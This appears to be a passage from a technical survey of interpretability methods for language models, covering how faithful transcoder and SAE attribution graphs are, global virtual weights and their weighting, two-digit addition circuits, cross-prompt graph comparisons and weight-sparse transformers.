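The standard graph was accurate for small changes but poor for large ones because of the hard cutoff between active and inactive features. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9, but the standard graph predicts only a drop of 0.2 in the second. Its relative error is about 0.97, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

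Removing one feature changed the set of active features in 84% of cases for this pair of SAEs, and the features that entered or left accounted for most of the total change. With an ordinary ReLU, which has no jump, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. CLTs with JumpReLU have a jump at each feature's threshold, so they may have the same problem, although Li tested only TopK and ReLU SAEs. Multiplying a feature's activation by 4 changed the active set in at least 95% of cases, which is a concern for experiments that rely on strong steering.

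More accurate predictions of the features did not lead to more accurate predictions of the model's output. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li put each graph's predicted layer-4 features back into the model, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error at its value from before the intervention. Li then measured how much this changed the score difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and compared that with the change the real intervention caused. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

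The cause was the reconstruction error, which changes during an intervention. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes sharply even if the network's activations barely change, and the reconstruction error has to change to compensate. The decoded contribution of the features that turned on or off was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the network's activations. Li's patch held the reconstruction error constant, so nothing cancelled the excess.

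The local replacement model also holds its error terms constant, and the one-token example showed that stored errors become wrong when the input changes. Li's result suggests that this can matter a lot in a trained network. Transcoder errors may behave differently, since a transcoder predicts an MLP's output instead of describing the residual stream, but a researcher can't assume that the error stays fixed when a feature changes.

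The problem especially affects paths with several steps. Li predicted the effect of a change across two layers by passing it through the features at the middle layer, which gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. A derivative taken straight through both layers, which kept the part of the change that the middle features missed, had an error of 0.053. The most readable explanation was therefore much less accurate. When researchers only need to know what an intervention does, Li recommends running the model again. For 48 interventions at one position, this took 2.93 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

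### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

A small network shows how a CLT can be perfect on every score that depends on outputs and still get the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, uses a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know the true steps. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

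$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then $e=1$. If they are equal, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of these nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no active features in the second layer. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false. The CLT had learned a lookup table instead of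 the two-step calculation.

The reconstruction is perfect, so the error terms in a local replacement model would be zero on all 16 inputs, and the completeness and replacement scores would both be 1. An attribution graph would show the inputs activating a first-layer feature and that feature producing the answer, but not that the second layer uses the first layer's results.

An ordinary ablation might not reveal the mistake. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, $e=g=1$ and $i=1$. In a simplified version of the lookup table, one feature writes $e$ and $g$ in the first layer and $i$ in the second. The comparison table shows the value of $i$ after different changes, with later layers free to respond.

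| Change | $i$ in the original | $i$ in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove what the lookup feature writes | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only $e$ between the layers | 0 | 1 |

Removing the lookup feature takes away $e$ and $g$ in the original network, so its second layer produces 0, as the graph would predict. This agreement doesn't show that the graph's path is right. The original and replacement models disagree only when researchers change the intermediate value, because the original's second layer depends on $e$, while in the replacement model the lookup feature has already written the answer.

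### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

The CLT's training objective favors the lookup table. For an input that makes the expression true, a faithful two-step description uses three active features, one for each XOR and one for the AND, while the lookup table uses one. The lookup table needs a separate feature for each combination of inputs, but this doesn't increase the penalty, which counts only active features.

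Writing to an extra layer also adds little to the penalty, because the penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. For ten vectors of length 1, this is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$, whereas ten separate features would have a total length of 10. The tanh makes the increase even smaller for strongly active features.

The shortcut becomes harder as the computation grows. An expression that joins ten XORs in the same way would be true for $2^{10}=1{,}024$ input combinations, so a full lookup table would need that many features for the true cases alone. The researchers acknowledge that real language models may not allow such simple tables. Their example shows that the shortcut is possible but gives no estimate of how often it occurs.

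One suggestion is to penalize the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to ten layers would be ten times the penalty for writing to one. A researcher who had informally tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen-3 models reported that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

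If the objective has this bias, CLTs for real models should rely more on early layers than per-layer transcoders do. The same researchers trained both on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and 12 to 15 active on average. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly with the same setup, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

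They then compared published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. In graphs from per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the top output token grew roughly evenly with depth. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers. This fits the argument about shortcuts, but the same pattern would appear if many concepts really appeared early and stayed relevant. A CLT feature counts at the layer where it reads, even if most of its effect comes from what it writes to much later layers.

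The per-layer and CLT graphs differ on a prompt from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features that promote any form of "sell" combine with features for present-tense verbs to produce this answer. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features. Its "sell" features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model has memorized the text.

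Steering supports the per-layer account. Suppressing the present-tense features made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The features were also active in the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. These results are good evidence that something the model computes at those layers affects the verb form. They don't show that the whole per-layer graph is right, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

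Ameisen and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in the Copenhagen analogy. In their per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced one another over several layers, but this pattern did not appear in the CLT graph. They say that the CLT would be unfaithful here if the original model also works this way.

### Inputs outside the training set

A reader of the XOR study suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1. On these, a lookup table should often give a different answer from the original network, and researchers could see whether per-layer transcoders do better. For example, suppose four lookup features handle the true cases, and one of them computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$. These four give the correct value of $i$ on the 16 original inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are 1, the original network has $e=2$, so $i=1$. All four lookup features are 0 on this input,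 so the replacement gives 0.

The reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would always match. The difference would not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it would matter to a researcher who wants to know which intermediate results the network computes, for example to monitor or change them.

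Olah (2025) found the same kind of failure in a single-layer transcoder, so cross-layer writing is not the only cause. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and preliminary note, Olah trained transcoders to copy a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Normally they learned the right solution. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that particular input, which the original network does not treat specially.

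Small changes reveal the difference. If the first value falls from 1 to 0.9, the original's first output falls to 0.9 and the other two stay at 1. A feature that recognizes the whole pattern can lower all three together. Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2 .$$

Training can estimate the Jacobian-matching penalty with little computation by using random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorized feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian with features that barely activate. He adds that a perfect match may not be desirable, because superposition blurs the Jacobian of a real MLP. Closer matching would address the disagreement that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3.

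### Accepting a path from a graph

Labels alone are a poor guide to which features matter. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two CLT features that seemed to represent green were active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

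Suppose a graph shows a path in which feature A activates feature B, and B activates C, which raises the score of a word. The following checks would make the path credible as a description of the original network:

1. Write down the predicted effects before intervening, including which features should not change, and fix the strengths and layers in advance. Li did this with the scaling factors and the criteria for success.
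2. Check how much of the input to A, B and C comes from error nodes. A large share means that something unknown is also driving the path.
3. Suppress A in the original network and look for effects on C and on the word. The effect on B is nearly guaranteed and should count for little.
4. Use several strengths, including a small change and complete removal, and report the results for every range of layers.
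5. Make the same change to features that have similar labels and activations but are not on the path. If they have the same effect, the path is not specific.
6. Change B while leaving A alone, and see whether C and the word respond. This tests the middle step, which the XOR lookup table gets wrong.
7. Repeat the main intervention with attention free to change. If the result is different, the explanation needs to include attention.
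8. Build a second graph with a different kind of dictionary, such as per-layer transcoders. If the two graphs disagree about an intermediate step, intervene on that step directly.
9. If suppressing one feature has no effect, suppress its near-duplicates with it before rejecting the path.

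## Moving from one prompt to claims about all inputs

A path that passes all these checks still describes the network on only one prompt, because the graph contains only that prompt's active features and frozen values. Researchers who trace the prompt about Dallas may find "Texas" features that raise the score of "Austin", but they can't tell from that graph whether the network names other state capitals in the same way.

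A feature can be narrower than a single prompt suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features seemed to become more specialized as the dictionary grew. A researcher who traced only one of these prompts could easily mistake its "say during" feature for a general one.

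Inactive features can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the graph omits the suppressed features because they are inactive, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping every feature active on at least one of the two.

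Researchers have tried to draw conclusions that hold beyond one prompt by reading connections from the dictionary's weights, comparing graphs from many prompts, and training networks or dictionaries to have few connections.

### Connection strengths that hold for every text

A source feature can affect a later one directly through the residual stream at the same token, through attention heads that carry its output to other tokens, or through other features in between. Only the direct effect has a strength that is the same in every text. For per-layer transcoders, this strength is the dot product of decoder and encoder that Dunefsky and colleagues separated from the source's activation. A CLT feature writes at several layers before the target reads, so its decoder vectors have to be added up first:

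$$V_{st} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} \Bigr\rangle .$$

This number is called a virtual weight because no single parameter of the network stores it. The virtual weights between all pairs of features are the simplest form of global weights. Suppose the source reads at layer 3, the target reads at layer 6, and the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 with the target's encoder. The virtual weight is their sum, 0.4. Whenever the source has an activation of 5 at a token, it adds 2 to the target's pre-activation at that token, whatever the text.

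An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of this direct contribution and the contribution through attention heads, which virtual weights leave out. Researchers can compute a fixed weight for the path through one head by applying the head's OV matrix to the decoder vector before taking the dot product. But the attention pattern scales that path on each prompt, so the fixed weight is of little use unless researchers also know when the head attends. In the acronym example, the "Digital" features act on the "say D_" features at a later token, so the virtual weights between the two groups do not contribute to those edges.

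Ameisen and colleagues point out that global weights are also properties of the replacement model. They compare the full set to a "connectome", the wiring diagram of a brain, and caution that the underlying network may use other algorithms. For example, the CLT that learned a lookup table for the XOR problem has definite global weights, but they describe the lookup table. Global weights also have no equivalent of an error node. If the dictionary has missed one of a feature's inputs, a local graph will usually show some of the feature's activation coming from an error, but the list of weights will have no entry for the missing input.

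### Interference

Almost every pair of features in different layers has a nonzero virtual weight, because millions of features share one residual stream and their directions have to overlap, as in superposition. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03. Among a million random directions, the one closest to a given direction would have a similarity of about 0.15. Some of a feature's largest weights can therefore come from chance overlap. These are called interference weights, and they have no effect in practice if the two features are never active together.

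For example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of these connections were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

They then estimated how common interference weights are. They sampled 1,000 features from their addition graphs, spread evenly across the layers, and computed every weight into and out of them. They then recorded which pairs of features were ever active together on about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. For many ranges of small weights, fewer than 10% of the pairs were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together, so keeping only the largest weights is not enough to remove interference. In a dictionary of 10 million features, 1,000 features have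 nearly 10 billion connections, so the top one in a million would still be nearly 10,000 weights.

The researchers treat this as suggestive, since 150 million tokens may not include the rare texts on which a connection matters. A connection with a strong negative weight can matter even if its source and target are never active together, because the source may reliably prevent the target from activating.

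### Weighting connections by how often features are active together

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of the two features' activations over a large sample of text. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\bigr]\,V_{ij},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct contribution of the source, counting only tokens on which the target is active. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the researchers prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

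$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

To see what information each measure keeps and loses, suppose the target is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 5 on two of them and 1 on the other eight.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's activation on the ten tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
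| Accompanies the target's strong activations | 0.2 | 4 on the two strong tokens | 0.0016 | 0.44 |
| Accompanies its weak activations | 0.2 | 1 on the eight weak tokens | 0.0016 | 0.09 |
| Active in almost any text | 0.01 | 20 on all ten | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| Inhibitor that keeps the target silent elsewhere | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures remove the unrelated feature despite its large weight. Only TWERA separates the two sources with weights of 0.2. The feature that is active almost everywhere scores high on both measures although its connection is very weak. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their CLT, where many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which features tend to occur together, and some of the connections it ranks highly may reflect only correlation.

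Missing the inhibitor is the more serious problem. It has the strongest connection in the table but scores exactly the same as the unrelated feature, because it keeps its target from being active at the same time. A TWERA ranking would therefore probably miss the link through which features for familiar people suppress the "can't answer" features. Attribution graphs have the same gap because they omit inactive features, so combining the two methods doesn't fill it.

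Global weights are attractive because they don't depend on the text, but weighting them makes the values depend partly on the sample. A connection that matters only in unusual texts, such as jailbreaks, may get a value near zero. The weighted values also still leave out attention.

Even so, reordering the game-name feature's connections by TWERA improved the results. Many unrelated features dropped out, while a similar game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers also saw that a general "harmful requests" feature takes input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But for the most part, they found global connections difficult to understand.

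### Addition

The clearest global circuit comes from two-digit addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could list every input. They used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. They read the raw virtual weights between these features, without reweighting them.

Most of the features fell into three groups. "Add" features detect a property of one of the numbers, such as ending in 6. Lookup-table features detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features detect a property of the result, such as ending in 5.

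A short argument explains why there has to be a middle step. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from each number plus a constant, so for any four numbers

$$\mathrm{pre}(x+y) + \mathrm{pre}(z+w) = \mathrm{pre}(x+w) + \mathrm{pre}(z+y).$$

Suppose a single feature read the two numbers directly and were active whenever the sum ends in 5. It would be active on 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so the left side would be positive. It would then also have to be active on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A lookup-table feature avoids this conflict because it covers only one combination. A sum feature can then collect all the combinations that give the same last digit.

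In the virtual weights, features that promote a number ending in 5 take input from the 6 + 9 features, the 7 + 8 features and so on. Ten ordered pairs of digits give a sum ending in 5, and the graph for 36 + 59 contains the branch for only one of them. Other lookup-table features deal with approximate size. Many features also raise the score of matching answers directly, and almost none represents the complete answer until the last layers. This agrees with an earlier study of neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, who described a network's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics".

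Restricting the study to addition removed most of the features that could interfere. The published map for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs, whereas a dictionary of 10 million features has about 50 trillion. The restriction also let the researchers check each feature's label against every problem. The missing attention paths matter less than they would in ordinary prose, because much of the calculation takes place at the "=" token after attention has brought the two numbers there.

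Filtering by domain also keeps inhibitory connections that TWERA would lose, because each feature has to be active on some addition problems, but two connected features don't have to be active on the same one.

The method is hard to extend to harmful requests, because there is no list of all of them and the features that detect them don't have neat plots. The map also describes the CLT. Interventions on 36 + 59 support the branches the network uses for that problem, but the evidence for most of the other branches comes from the weights.

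### Comparing graphs from many prompts

ERA is close to an average of attribution graphs that includes only effects within one token position. Other researchers compute the full graphs, including the edges that pass through attention, and look for patterns that recur across prompts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for the concepts of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They built each graph backwards from the score of a linear probe instead of from a next token. A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a learned direction. They used CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

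For each concept, the researchers compared the graphs of 100 prompts. The graphs shared a core of features but differed considerably outside it. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is some evidence of stability, but a random feature is a weak baseline because it will rarely appear in any particular graph. The researchers also selected the core features for their ability to predict scores across prompts, which a feature that appears only once can hardly do.

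A feature's frequency across prompts is not enough to support a claim about all inputs, as three recurring features show. One toxicity feature, present in about half the prompts, responds to insults about a person's intelligence, which makes sense for a toxicity detector. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the type of text. A reasoning feature appeared on 71 prompts that required several steps and on none that required recalling one fact, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the multi-step questions. All three features are stable, but the sentiment and reasoning features may reflect how the datasets were written.

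The same study shows that a graph is specific to the output being traced. In Gemma 2 2B, Palit and colleagues removed the features that appeared only in the graph for the toxicity probe. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. When they instead removed the features that appeared only in the graph for the next token, the token changed on every prompt and the average probe score fell only to 101.8. The effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph changed the next token in 25% of cases.

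Some comparisons don't require the same features to recur. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* starts from the hypothesis that sound and faulty reasoning steps leave different "structural fingerprints" in their graphs. Palit and colleagues averaged 35 structural measures over the prompts for each concept and layer to predict the probe's accuracy at that layer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.08 for predictions based on the layer alone. However, the test held out individual layers, not whole concepts. In the examples they plot, graphs for neighbouring layers overlap by about 90% from the middle layers on, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test cases. Even a strong correlation of this kind only identifies graphs with similar structure and doesn't show what the network computes.

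Researchers can also compare what each feature does across prompts before grouping it with others. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start from one prompt's graph and have a language model write four or five related prompts with the same structure. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in Gemma 2 2B peaks on "is". Across the other prompts it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so they label it as a feature that promotes "capital" rather than one that detects "is". They then merge features that have the same role and name.

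To test the groups, they suppressed the groups for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the second entity. They let attention change in response. As a control, they changed the same number of random features outside the groups, with the same distribution over layers.

| Question | Pairs tested | Answer switched, grouped features | Answer switched, random features |
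|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's creator | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The absolute rates are generous, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a better amplification when the default failed. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the gap between the columns is good evidence that the groups matter. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic groups switched the answer in 40 cases and a human annotator's groups did so in 38.

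Among the state capitals, the results varied with the target. The same combination of groups often worked for a given target state from many different source states. Most states could serve as sources, but a few, including Nevada, Maine and Alaska, barely worked as targets. Birardi and Paulo think this is probably because the model gives the capitals of those states a low probability, and often doesn't rank them first, even without an intervention. A high average over a family of prompts can therefore hide entities for which the groups hardly work.

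These results extend a circuit from one entity to dozens, but only for questions that follow a common pattern. They don't show whether the network uses the same groups when it mentions a capital in the middle of a story. The "during" experiment suggests that counting the individual features two circuits share understates how similar they are, because different features may play the same role on different prompts.

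### Networks with few connections

Interference arises because nearly every feature connects to every other. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoid most of it by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

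They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it while every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar loss on the training data. Removing only a circuit's parts from the network severely damaged performance on the task.

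In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that researchers could understand the circuit without data from the task because there are so few connections.

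The next circuit they studied was harder to trace. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The main components have 283 connections, and other components that the researchers left out of their account have 1,217 more. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples from the task.

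Once researchers understood the mechanism, they could predict behaviour on new inputs. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The complete model did close such lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it use too many. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. A graph of one short list would have given no reason to expect this failure.

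### Linking a sparse network to an ordinary one

A separately trained sparse network may reach the same loss as a dense one by different means, so a circuit found in it is at most a hypothesis about the dense one. Replacing dense models with sparse ones is also impractical. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to match the ability of dense ones, and have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

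To study an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it and connect the two with "bridges". Before every attention and MLP component, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training penalizes translation errors, as well as any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid networks that switch from one model to the other at a single point. The hybrid penalty resembles the bridging loss that Hu and colleagues used for transcoders. Without it, the translated activations could look similar while the sparse model used them differently.

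The researchers tested two pairs of four-layer models. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to its value for a single mark, and mapped that change back to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

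These are preliminary results for two tasks, using signals the researchers chose by hand. A successful edit shows that both models represent the type of quotation mark at that point, but they could still compute it differently. The bridged model is a kind of global replacement model, and researchers would need to check its intermediate steps in the dense network, as they do for transcoders. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training bridged models on a narrow but important set of texts, such as cases of deception or refusal.

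### Dictionaries with few connections

Researchers can also keep the original network and limit the connections in the dictionary. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, researchers trained a CLT, together with SAEs for the attention outputs, so that each feature could take input from only a limited set of earlier features. A learned mask, the same for every text, sets all other virtual weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights can be negative, which preserves inhibitory links, and the method doesn't need co-activation statistics. Training also included ordinary runs on the original network's activations, to keep the sparse version from computing them differently than the original network does.

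Reconstruction improved as the number of allowed connections grew, but the error stayed high, partly because most features died during training. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections seemed interpretable, but the researcher doubted that they were more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary. A limit on connections works badly when the dictionary has split a concept into many narrow features, because a feature for animals, for instance, might need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards and cats.

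The mask is also hard to scale, since a dictionary of 10 million features would need about 50 trillion entries, one for each pair. Researchers could store only the pairs that are often active together, but this would bring back the bias against inhibitory links. The experiment took its attention patterns from the original network, so even a perfectly readable set of connections would not explain why each head attends where it does.
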